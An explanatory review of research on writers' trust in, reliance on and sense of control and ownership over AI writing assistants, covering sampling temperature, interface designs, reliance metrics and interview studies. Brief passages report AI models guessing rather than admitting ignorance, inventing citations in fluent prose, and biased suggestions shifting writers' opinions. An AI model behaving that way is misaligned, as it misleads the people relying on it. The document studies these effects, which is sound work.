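# Writers' trust in and sense of control over AI writing assistants

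## What trust, reliance, control and ownership mean in writing with AI

A writing assistant is a tool that uses a language model to propose, continue, edit or comment on a writer's text. Such tools range from phone keyboards that offer the next few words to chatbots that draft whole essays on request. A suggestion here means any text or advice the assistant offers, whether or not the writer uses it. Writers must decide which suggestions to trust and how much control over the text to keep. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied both decisions, mostly since 2018. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers from the field and interviewed 15 writers about which parts of the work they wanted to keep doing themselves.

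To illustrate these terms, we can imagine someone writing a story on a phone about their time in a sports league. The story has reached a locker room, where the team has just had to get rid of its old shoes. The assistant suggests three ways to continue. Two are bland, and the third reads, "There was a guy with a new shoe in his old sock." The story and this suggestion appear in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022), in a screenshot of a prototype that ran on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

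Trust is the writer's belief that the assistant will reliably help with the task. Writers have some level of trust before the assistant suggests a sentence, and the suggestion may lower it. Reliance is what the writer does with the suggestion, such as accepting, reworking or ignoring it. Trust and reliance often don't match. A tired writer with a deadline may accept text from an assistant they distrust, and a writer who trusts the assistant may still reject a sentence that doesn't suit the story.

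Trust also differs from self-efficacy, the writer's belief that they could do the task alone. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to rate both on a seven-point scale after every exchange with a chatbot while they wrote an argumentative essay. On average, trust rose by about 0.11 points per exchange and self-efficacy fell by about the same amount. A single question about "confidence" would have hidden that the two moved in opposite directions.

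Suppose the writer rejects the sock sentence, but it reminds them of a teammate who always wore one odd shoe, and they write a paragraph about him. Many researchers would count the suggestion as unusable because the writer kept none of its words. The writer typed every word and would probably report a strong sense of control, which is the feeling of directing the writing. Yet the paragraph would not exist without the suggestion. Sense of control differs from the AI's actual influence on the text, so a study that measures only one cannot answer questions about the other.

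Park and colleagues measured both people's feeling of control and the chatbot's influence on their essays. They asked people how far they agreed that they had been in control of the writing process. To measure influence, they took the chatbot's text, removed whatever merely restated the person's own messages, and compared the rest with the finished essay, once by counting shared three-word sequences and once by similarity of meaning, which catches paraphrase. Both comparisons would largely miss the teammate with the odd shoe, so measures of this kind probably understate how far suggestions shape a text.

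Ownership is the writer's feeling that the text is their own. It tends to go with a sense of control, but not always. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) had eight colleagues at their own institution make images, stories and videos with a tool that asked them questions before it produced anything. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no change, participants rated control at 3.89 on average and ownership at 3.22. Their willingness to claim public credit, which Wang and Pushkarna call authorship and treat separately, averaged 2.75. Eight people are too few to establish an average, and one participant's complaint is more informative than the numbers. This participant had picked from the options at every step, but by the end felt no ownership and no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted.

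### How a model produces a continuation

GPT-2 built the sock sentence a word at a time. A language model takes the text so far and computes a score for every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The temperature, written T, is a setting that makes the draw more or less random:

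probability of a word ∝ exp(score / T)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each word's probability is its exp(score / T) divided by the sum of exp(score / T) over all the candidates.

Suppose that after "a new shoe in his old" only three words were possible, with the invented scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sock | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
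| car | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| basketball | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Temperature never changes the ranking of the words. A higher temperature brings their probabilities closer together, and a temperature close to zero makes the top word almost certain. Small differences at each word add up over a phrase. If these same odds applied at each of twelve words, the model would have about a 68% chance of drawing the lowest-scoring word at least once at T = 1, and about a 92% chance at T = 2.

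In this example the top word makes nonsense, while the second works because a new shoe can lie in an old car. The scores come from patterns in the model's training text, where shoes and socks appear together very often, and no step in the procedure checks whether a shoe fits inside a sock. Still, words usually score low because they fit badly, so raising the temperature tends to make the text both more surprising and less coherent, and the setting can't be used to get only the surprise. Developers have since trained models much further to follow instructions and answer questions, which makes blunders like the sock sentence much rarer. The models behind today's chatbots still generally write one token at a time.

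### What each interface lets the writer decide

An inline suggestion is a continuation shown at the cursor, which the writer can accept, edit or ignore. Google's Smart Compose, which completes phrases in email, shows one at a time. The writer controls the direction of the text and makes a quick decision about a few words. However, the writer does not choose when a suggestion appears, and has usually read it before deciding whether to use it.

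A list of suggestions gives writers more choice. In Lehmann and colleagues' prototype, three phrases of eight to twelve words appeared after the writer stopped editing for two seconds, and the writer could press a button to get new ones. Half of the 18 participants thought three options were too few. Writers can reject the whole list, but the assistant still determines what is on it.

Lehmann and colleagues also built the reverse arrangement. The model added one word per second on its own, and the person stopped it to make corrections. Each participant wrote a birthday email and a short vacation story with each version, and again by plain typing. The results separate effort from ownership rather neatly:

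| | Typing alone | List of suggestions | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average keystrokes | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Average uses of backspace | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Median rating of own authorship (1 to 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Participants worked at least as hard on the continuous text as on their own typing, but felt least that they had written it. With the list, they pressed about half as many keys and mostly still felt they had written the text. Editing the AI's sentences seems to give writers less sense of ownership than choosing among them, at least in short texts by a small group of mostly young men. With both versions, participants said the tool had influenced their wording.

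Chat leaves the most choices to the writer, who decides what to ask for and what to carry over into the document. The writer can request anything from a synonym to an entire essay. Of the 1,410 requests that Park and colleagues recorded, 26% asked for a draft, an outline or part of a draft, 22% for edits, and only 7% for a review of what the person had written. A writer who asks for a full draft hands the AI hundreds of small decisions in one message, and can reverse only those they notice.

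When an assistant comments on existing text, it points to a weak argument or an unclear paragraph, and the writer decides whether to revise and in what words. Reza and colleagues call this critical feedback, one of four kinds of support in their review, alongside structured guidance, guided exploration and active co-writing. How well comments preserve a writer's control depends on what the writer wants to control. In the interviews, writers concerned mainly with content, such as academics, cared most about owning the planning, while creative writers cared more about putting ideas into words and revising them. A comment that redirects the argument could therefore trouble a historian more than a phrase suggested inline would, and a novelist may well feel the opposite.

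Designers can also move the decision earlier. Wang and Pushkarna's tool asked clarifying questions, each with three to five answers and a "You Decide" button that let the model choose. Or designers can slow the decision down with friction, a step deliberately added before a writer can accept a suggestion. Park and colleagues' interface used a related kind of pause to collect measurements, locking the chat box and the essay until the person had rated their trust and self-efficacy. About 77% of participants said the ratings did not affect how they used the chatbot, and 19% said the ratings distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices.

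### The ways a suggestion can be bad

Appropriate reliance means accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones. Over-reliance means accepting bad suggestions, and under-reliance means rejecting good ones. All three terms, and the measures researchers build on them, assume that someone can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. In writing, a suggestion can be bad in several unrelated ways.

AI-generated text can be incoherent, meaning that it does not fit the preceding text or does not make sense. This was the main complaint about GPT-2, whose continuations tended to become incoherent within a few sentences, though some novelists liked it for that reason. Lehmann and colleagues' participants spent effort deleting text that missed their meaning, and seven asked for a better language model, but the disadvantage of continuous text they named most often was lack of control, which 12 of the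 18 mentioned. The two complaints are hard to separate, because a writer cannot steer text that wanders. Incoherence is at least visible to anyone who reads the sentence.

Errors are harder to notice in fluent text. An assistant can cite a study that nobody carried out, in prose as smooth as the true sentences around it, and the writer has to look outside the text to find the error. Park and colleagues think this helps explain why trust rose in their experiment. In their interpretation, people judge replies by fluency and coherence because an essay has no single right answer to check against, so every fluent reply looks like another success. They did not test this explanation separately.

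Even the best current models differ widely in how often they state falsehoods. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models hard factual questions and reports how often each one guesses when it does not have the answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave figures of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

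These percentages are shares of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly and guessed on 4% of the rest, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 2 questions in 100. A model that guesses often may still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at a higher rate than its predecessor, yet only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of the questions correctly. The test uses factual questions, not essays or stories, so it doesn't measure how often false claims end up in a finished text. It does show that the trust a writer learns to place in one leading model can be badly wrong for another, and the prose will give the writer little warning.

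AI writing assistants produce clichés because they favor the most probable next word, which is close to what many other people would have written. Lehmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who typed with suggestions wrote shorter and more predictable text and, in business email, used more standard phrases. No single stock phrase is an error, and the loss of variety shows only when someone compares many texts, which an individual writer rarely has reason to do.

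Bias is even harder for the writer to notice, because an assistant's suggestions can favor one side of a question while each sentence is true, apt and well written. Reza and colleagues cite experiments in which biased models changed both what people wrote and their opinions.

Finally, a suggestion can be coherent, true, fresh and fair and still be wrong for the writer's purpose. Most of Lehmann and colleagues' participants preferred plain typing for the birthday email, and they most often said this was because it made personal details easier to include. No model could have supplied those details from the opening line. Better models have not eliminated this fault. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, though this is one user's judgment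 of the model in general use, not a measurement of its writing. Writers are best placed to notice this kind of fault, provided they had a purpose in mind before they read the suggestion.

An assistant's reliability therefore depends on the task and on which quality is being judged. A model that rarely makes unsupported factual claims may still produce clichés, and a temperature setting that spoils a cover letter may suit a poem.

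### Four views and where they part

Researchers and writers have drawn different conclusions from this. One view is that a writer's trust in an assistant should match the reliability of its suggestions. Another is that writers should keep control of the decisions that matter to them, even when the assistant would have made them well. A third, which comes largely from the GPT-2 years, is that incoherent suggestions can be useful because they lead writers in unexpected directions. A fourth is that assistants influence writers without their noticing, so careful judgment and a feeling of control offer little protection.

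A writer could easily hold the first two views together, and the third mainly adds that a bad continuation is not always a bad suggestion. The fourth is a more serious challenge to the others because, if people cannot detect the influence, they can neither match their trust to it nor keep control over it. The teammate with the odd shoe, a success on the third view, would then be a warning.

Much of the disagreement is about questions that experiments can address. Do writers learn from experience which suggestions to trust when nobody tells them which of their choices were mistakes? Do strange suggestions improve the finished text, or only make writing more enjoyable? Can a change to the tool, such as added friction or a different way of showing options, help people judge suggestions better and keep actual control, or does it only make them feel more in control?

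## The case for matching trust to reliability

The view that a writer's trust should match an assistant's reliability comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and opened with failures caused by too much trust and by too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot so much that they did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See therefore told designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

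Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They add that trust should also be specific, varying with the machine's reliability at each function and in each situation. Specificity matters in writing because the same assistant may be excellent at grammar and poor at citations. A writer who trusts all its output moderately could be right on average and still accept invented references and reject good advice about commas.

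Matching trust to reliability requires writers to accept good output more readily than bad, but not to catch every error. Checking takes time, and Lee and See point out that relying on an imperfect machine can be reasonable even though it will sometimes lead to a wrong outcome. Asking people how much they trust an assistant is a poor way to find out whether they accept good output more readily. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Researchers have therefore turned to measuring what people do.

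### Measuring reliance with two numbers

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a procedure with three steps. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. The first answer is essential. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, the final answer shows nothing about reliance, because the person might have ignored the AI completely. Schemmer and colleagues discard those cases and keep the ones in which exactly one of the two was right. From these they calculate two ratios:

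relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person keeps their own correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Someone who always recognized the better answer would score 1 on both.

Suppose someone writes a pamphlet on local history, fills in the dates from memory and asks an assistant to check them. The two disagree about 20 dates. In 10 cases the assistant is right and the writer wrong, and the writer switches in 8 of them, so RAIR is 0.8. In the other 10 the writer is right and the assistant wrong, and the writer holds firm in only 4, so RSR is 0.4. Overall, the writer has accepted 14 of 20 corrections, or 70%. Two other writers could have the same acceptance rate and do much better or worse:

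| | Good corrections accepted (of 10) | Bad corrections accepted (of 10) | Acceptance rate | RAIR | RSR | Dates right at the end (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer in the example | 8 | 6 | 70% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 12 |
| More discerning writer | 10 | 4 | 70% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16 |
| Writer who cannot tell | 7 | 7 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 10 |

The last writer would also have ended with 10 correct dates by accepting every correction or by rejecting them all. The strongest argument for the view is that when the assistant is right in half of the disagreements, changing the amount of trust achieves nothing unless the writer can also tell good corrections from bad. The acceptance rate is even less informative if it includes the dates on which writer and assistant agreed. With 80 such dates in the pamphlet, all three writers would appear to have followed the assistant 94% of the time.

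The table also gives a quick test of how well a person can tell good advice from bad. A person who cannot tell them apart accepts both equally often, so their RAIR and RSR add up to 1. The further the sum rises above 1, the better the person's discernment.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews with advice from a model that was normally right 86% of the time, but the experimenters picked reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. Half of the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the model.

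| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

In the group without explanations, people accepted 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice, which suggests they could barely tell the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR to mean that people could recognize wrong advice, but ignoring the model at random seven times out of ten would have produced nearly the same result. With explanations, the gap grew to about 8 points, which suggests some discernment, though the rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant. Average trust barely differed between the groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change.

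People were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews on their own, so they had little basis for judging the advice. Discernment also depends on the kind of error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. A writer can learn that an assistant tends to invent citations, but can't learn to predict an occasional wrong date in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

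Later experiments confirm that a single figure can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, so they made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people with explanations were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for people without explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. If most of the advice is right, people can improve their score just by following more of it.

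### What the reliance experiments cover

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. The experiments defined it in three ways. Ten count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and any rejection of right advice as under-reliance, whatever the person thought first. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The remaining two measure whether the AI's influence left people better or worse off than their own judgment would have. If the pamphlet writer and the assistant both had the same wrong date and the writer kept it, the first definition would count this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' measures would leave it out. Rates of over-reliance from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

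Attempts to improve how people rely on AI have had mixed effects. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative one and six with no clear effect. Methods that made people think harder before accepting advice, or gave them a second opinion, tended to help. Showing people how uncertain the AI was had no effect, and neither did several common types of explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) had already concluded that explanations rarely led people to rely on AI appropriately. This is a problem for tool designers more than for the view itself, which defines good reliance and can be right even if good reliance is hard to achieve. But advice to match trust to reliability is of limited use to writers if few of them can follow it.

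In 20 of the 22 studies, participants were novices at the task, and seven studies used a simulated AI. A professional editor might spot bad suggestions that a novice would accept, or might be too sure of their own judgment to accept good ones. Some evidence suggests that overconfidence has this effect, though it doesn't come from professionals. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice, and those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, but those who had underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately than before. A general warning to trust AI less could do similar harm to writers who already trust it too little.

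### AI advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

People who are unsure of an answer can also decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how access to AI advice affects whether people do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could say they did not know or leave the answer blank. The experimenters chose details that online text rarely mentions, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost every answer wrong. In the first four experiments people could ask for the model's advice, and in the last it appeared automatically.

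In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No payment, without AI | No payment, with AI | Payment, without AI | Payment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live advice on request) | 36% | 6% | | |
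| 1b (recorded advice on request) | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 (recorded advice on request) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (as 2, with a reminder of the payment at each question) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (as 3, but advice appears automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people who had access to the AI answered about 9% of the questions correctly, against 27.5% for people without it, so they must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. They were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 on a 100-point scale against 29.6 for people without AI in the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence.

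Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the third experiment, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share of correct answers among those with AI rose from 11% to 16%. In the fourth, it rose from 7% to 14%. Both increases left accuracy well below the 27% that people achieved without AI. At the rates in the fourth experiment, a paid participant would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions with AI advice and about 4 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to make people admit ignorance when AI was available, but the results did not support this.

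Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That seems too strong. Participants had no obvious way of knowing that the model would fail on these questions, and it is not foolish to defer to a tool that is usually right elsewhere. Their trust lacked specificity in Lee and See's sense, because trust they may have gained from AI's answers to other questions carried over to a kind of question that this model handled badly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test advice that is usually right. Some newer models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly, so the experiments do not show how often people using a current assistant would be misled.

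The fourth experiment most resembles writing with inline suggestions, which also appear without the writer asking. For a writer, the equivalent of answering "I don't know" might be leaving a gap in the draft or a note to check a figure later. If the film trivia results apply to writing, a fluent suggestion will often fill that gap before the writer has decided whether they know enough to fill it. That would matter in an essay or a news report, but the effect is less clear in a story, where the writer may be free to make the answer up.

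### When writing has no correct answer

The main objection to this view is that RAIR and RSR require a correct answer and a first human answer, and fiction often has neither. In the locker-room story, there is no correct next sentence after the team gets rid of its old shoes. The writer may not have had a sentence in mind when the suggestions appeared, so there may be no first answer to compare with the final one. An experimenter could have writers compose their own sentence before seeing any suggestions, but that would remove much of the reason people use inline suggestions, and there would still be no correct sentence.

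Researchers who study reliance accept much of this. Raees and Papangelis note that output from generative AI often has no fixed right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people may rely on part of a reply and reject the rest, or follow its direction without using any of its words. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice, so fiction is not the only difficult case. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes measuring only how closely the finished text resembles the AI's text. This requires no correct answer, but a high similarity score cannot show whether the writer was right to keep the AI's words, which is the question at issue.

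One reply to the objection is that experimenters can create right answers by planting errors in the suggestions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip. People who accepted more of it tended to copy whole sections at once. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the false information anyway. The method also works for AI-assisted writing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors, and were generally less accurate on those three. The two error-free tasks were also necessary, because otherwise a person who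 rejected everything would have seemed to have perfect judgment.

Planted errors can even be used in some creative tasks. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) asked people for alternative uses of a household item and offered them AI suggestions, some plausible and some impossible. The task has no single correct answer, but an impossible use is clearly bad. The 992 participants had spent five days discussing relationships with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot had personal information about them accepted no more impossible suggestions than the rest. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones. An experimenter could similarly plant contradictions in suggestions for a story, such as a player lacing up the old shoes that the team has just thrown away.

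This reply works for facts and for consistency with what the writer has already established, but for little else. Facts and consistency cover most of what can go wrong in a news report and some of what can go wrong in a novel. Liu and colleagues chose their tasks partly because the results were easy to measure, and a writer could reject every planted contradiction and still fill a story with clichés. The method can also penalize a good decision. An experimenter would probably mark the new shoe in the old sock as an error, but a comic writer might want it for that reason.

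The other reply is to judge each suggestion against the writer's stated aim. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something close to this for open-ended tasks, but they judge the outcome of the whole task. They would call reliance appropriate if the person relied on the AI and got the result they wanted, and over-reliance if the person relied on it and did not. Under-reliance would mean failing without the AI when relying on it would have brought success. To apply this to single suggestions, the writer would have to say beforehand what the piece should do, for instance that the story should be funny, stay in the locker room and include nothing that didn't happen.

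Researchers already score AI-written stories in a similar way. *R2-Write* (2026) uses a separate set of criteria for each writing task because there is no correct answer to compare with. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) turns each task's requirements into a checklist and gives a story 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item. It scores writing quality separately, on scales that include originality and characterization. This separation is right because a story can satisfy every item and still be dull. Writers could add originality to their own lists, but then someone would have to judge it.

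It matters who judges whether a suggestion served the writer's aim. Writers asked just after accepting a suggestion will nearly always say that it did, and over-reliance will seem to disappear. A better test would have other readers apply the writer's criteria, or have the writer return weeks later and judge accepted and rejected suggestions without knowing which were which. Either would give the equivalent of a right answer for that writer and that piece, though people would disagree about it more than about a fact such as a date.

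A more serious difficulty is that aims change during writing. The writer who remembered the teammate with the odd shoe may have set out to write about a lost game and ended up with a portrait of the teammate. The sock suggestion led the writer away from the original aim but was the most useful suggestion of the day for the final one. However, almost anything the writer kept would seem useful when judged by the final aim, because the suggestions helped to form it. Writers could restate their aims from time to time, before looking at new suggestions. This would show when an aim had changed, but not whether the writer or the assistant had changed it.

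## The case for keeping the writer in control

Many writers would object if an assistant turned their story about a lost game into a portrait of a teammate, even if the portrait was better than the story would have been. Trusting an assistant only as much as its reliability warrants does not address this concern, because even a perfectly reliable assistant could take over the part of the work that the writer wanted to do.

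People who want writers to keep control can still accept AI help, but they think tools should let writers choose which parts of the work to hand over. Most of the evidence about what writers want comes from interviews, which are good for learning people's reasons but cannot show how common those reasons are.

### What writers want to protect

Some writers could lose the pleasure of the work. Biermann, Ma and Yoon, computer scientists at the University of British Columbia, showed seven hobbyists and 13 professional writers designs for imaginary AI writers and asked how working with one would change their practice. They reported in *Rather than threaten jobs artificial intelligence should collaborate with human writers* (Stuff, 2022) that writers wanted AI to respect both their productivity and the emotional value they found in writing, and that hobbyists spoke of finding joy in the process.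 A tool that drafts a hobbyist's story in ten seconds may remove the reason for writing it. This worry is different from losing work to a machine, and Yoon says in UBC Science's *Storytellers want AI writers to respect their personal values and writing strategies* (2022) that the study was "not about being replaced by AI".

Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, asked 19 professional writers what authenticity meant to them, then had each write two passages of about 200 words with suggestions from GPT-4. The writers relied least on the definition that literary scholars mostly use, which is whether the text is recognizably the author's. Several cared about who had produced the words, and most cared about whether the work came from their own experience and feelings. A poet who had ghostwritten articles on subjects that did not interest them remembered being unable to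 find words that would make the articles distinctive. A romance writer said that ChatGPT could assemble a story of Asian American life from online sources, but doubted that it would be authentic.

A model that imitated a writer perfectly would remove their worry about authenticity if they defined it as a quality of the text. If they define it by how the text was produced, better imitation does not help, and neither does learning that readers can't tell the difference.

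Hwang and colleagues showed 30 avid readers passages by six of the writers, some written alone and some with AI. Readers rated how much they liked each passage on a five-point scale. The solo passages averaged 3.88 and the two kinds of assisted passage 3.65 and 3.74, differences that could easily be due to chance. Readers also rated how likely each passage was to be the work of a human alone. Here the solo passages averaged 3.73 and the assisted ones 3.00 and 3.09, and these gaps were statistically significant. The results are therefore less clear-cut than Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that readers could not distinguish the assisted work. Readers seem to have sensed a difference without minding it much, but they were reading short passages by strangers. People who have followed a novelist for years might mind more.

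Writers also value effort. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed nine professional creative writers and nine other people after each had spent 15 minutes with a tool that continued their stories. The title comes from a novelist's anecdote that cooks in the 1950s felt using instant pancake mix was cheating, so the makers told them to add an egg, which the mix didn't need. Participants disagreed about what they had to contribute for a text to feel like their own. Some thought it was theirs if the wording was, others if the ideas were, and others only if they had worked hard on it. A poet wanted to be able to say "that I sweated it out". For writers who feel this way, an assistant that saves effort also reduces their sense of ownership, however good its suggestions are.

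### What writers guard and what they give away

The 15 writers whom Reza and colleagues interviewed all wanted the final say, but they divided the rest of the work very differently. Three of them illustrate the range:

| Writer | Writing | Keeps | Hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Literary fiction | The sentences, including deliberate breaches of grammar | Little, though open to suggestions when editing |
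| The same novelist | Research papers | The research | Most of the write-up |
| Hobbyist | Fantasy | Dialogue and characters' thoughts | Opening prompts, early world-building, descriptions of scenes, grammar |
| Non-fiction writer | Non-fiction | Ideas and the logic connecting them | Organizing and polishing |

The novelist's two rows show that the disagreement is only partly between people who like AI and people who don't. This writer thought the ideas in their fiction were often already circulating in the culture, and that their sentences made the work distinctive. In a research paper, strict conventions left little room for sentences of their own, so they were happy to delegate the wording. Reza and colleagues conclude that writers guard whatever they see as their main contribution, and that this contribution changes from piece to piece.

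How much writers delegate also depends on their circumstances. Writers short of time gave ChatGPT a list of points and asked for a draft. One would hand over almost all of a routine email but let AI do little on an important project. Another let Gmail finish emails with "Yours sincerely", though they found this ironic. The hobbyist delegated descriptions of scenes partly because they did not think they were good at them. This is sensible but risky, because people are often worst at judging the kind of writing they do worst, and such a writer may be unable to tell a good description from a stale one.

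Distrust can also protect a writer's sense of control. One participant in Reza and colleagues' study disliked AI's style, found faults in every paragraph it produced, and said this was how they had kept a total sense of ownership. By the measures in the previous section, such a writer might well be under-relying on the assistant, but they would probably not consider this a problem.

Writers disagree even about whether they want AI's help at the same stage of the work. The fantasy hobbyist used AI to get past the search for an idea and "jump straight into writing". Reza and colleagues also cite earlier interviews in which some writers considered the struggle with writer's block part of being a writer. An assistant that offers ideas would help the hobbyist but take away something those writers value.

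Writers also disagree about AI that imitates their style. Hwang and colleagues gave each writer two versions of an AI writing tool, one of which worked from a sample of the writer's own prose. Most writers preferred that version because its suggestions needed less rewriting. But a professional writer interviewed by Reza and colleagues said they would feel "a little violated" if an AI trained itself on their style and tried to emulate it.

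### Deciding what goes in

Most of the writers in Hwang and colleagues' study thought that a text written with AI could be authentic as long as they had contributed more than the AI. They judged contribution by "content gatekeeping", meaning that the writer actively decides what goes into the text, whoever first produced it, rather than by word count. They were most comfortable using AI in the middle of the process, when they had a direction but had not yet worked out their ideas. Nearly all said they seldom began without some vision of the piece, and they worried that without one they would end up following the AI's suggestions.

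Some writers start without a clear idea of what they want to write. One novelist in Carrera and colleagues' study described writing as inviting their subconscious to surprise them, and large blocks of AI text got in the way of this. Another improvised and used chance, and wanted to see whether the tool could produce something suitable without being told what to aim for. An interface that asks for precise instructions would take away such writers' control over how they write, even though it would seem to give them more control.

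Gatekeeping is also an easy standard to meet, since a writer can accept every suggestion as long as they consider each one. Writers may not know how well they are meeting it. Many of Hwang and colleagues' participants believed they had contributed much more with the version that did not imitate their style. In the logs, there was no significant difference between the versions in how often writers asked for suggestions or what share they accepted. The writers could still have been right, because they may have revised the accepted text more heavily, which an acceptance rate does not measure. Individual differences were also large. One writer accepted 71% of the suggestions in their own style and 20% of the others.

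Carrera and colleagues showed a clearer gap between how much control people felt they had and how much they actually had. Each participant used one of three versions of a tool running on GPT-3.5. One version looked like a chat, one had a single sparkling button, and one had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity, but these menus and sliders had no effect. Even so, one of the six people who used them said that being able to change the settings made users more confident about the text. Another tried to turn down the verbosity halfway through and noticed that it made little difference.

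Carrera and colleagues also suggest that the chat version led people to care more about ideas than wording. This is harder to accept, because only six people used each version and one of the people they quote in support had used the sliders instead. The dummy controls are more informative, because even one person feeling in control of a setting that does nothing shows that the feeling can be wrong. Nearly all the experiments on control and ownership rely on what people say they felt.

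### Claiming a text without feeling it is one's own

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of producing a postcard from an imagined visit to New York. Each of 30 people wrote one card alone, changed up to 30 words of a card written by GPT-3, chose one of three AI-written cards, and simply received another. They then posted all four on a website and filled in the author's name themselves. Afterwards they marked, on a line from "me" to "AI", who should own each text and who had controlled its content.

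People felt less ownership of all three kinds of AI card than of the card they had written, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. They felt more in control when editing than when choosing, but their sense of control did not differ between choosing among three cards and receiving one. Control and ownership were only loosely related. After accounting for the method, Draxler and colleagues found that a 10-point increase in feeling in control went with an increase of about 2 points in ownership, on 100-point scales.

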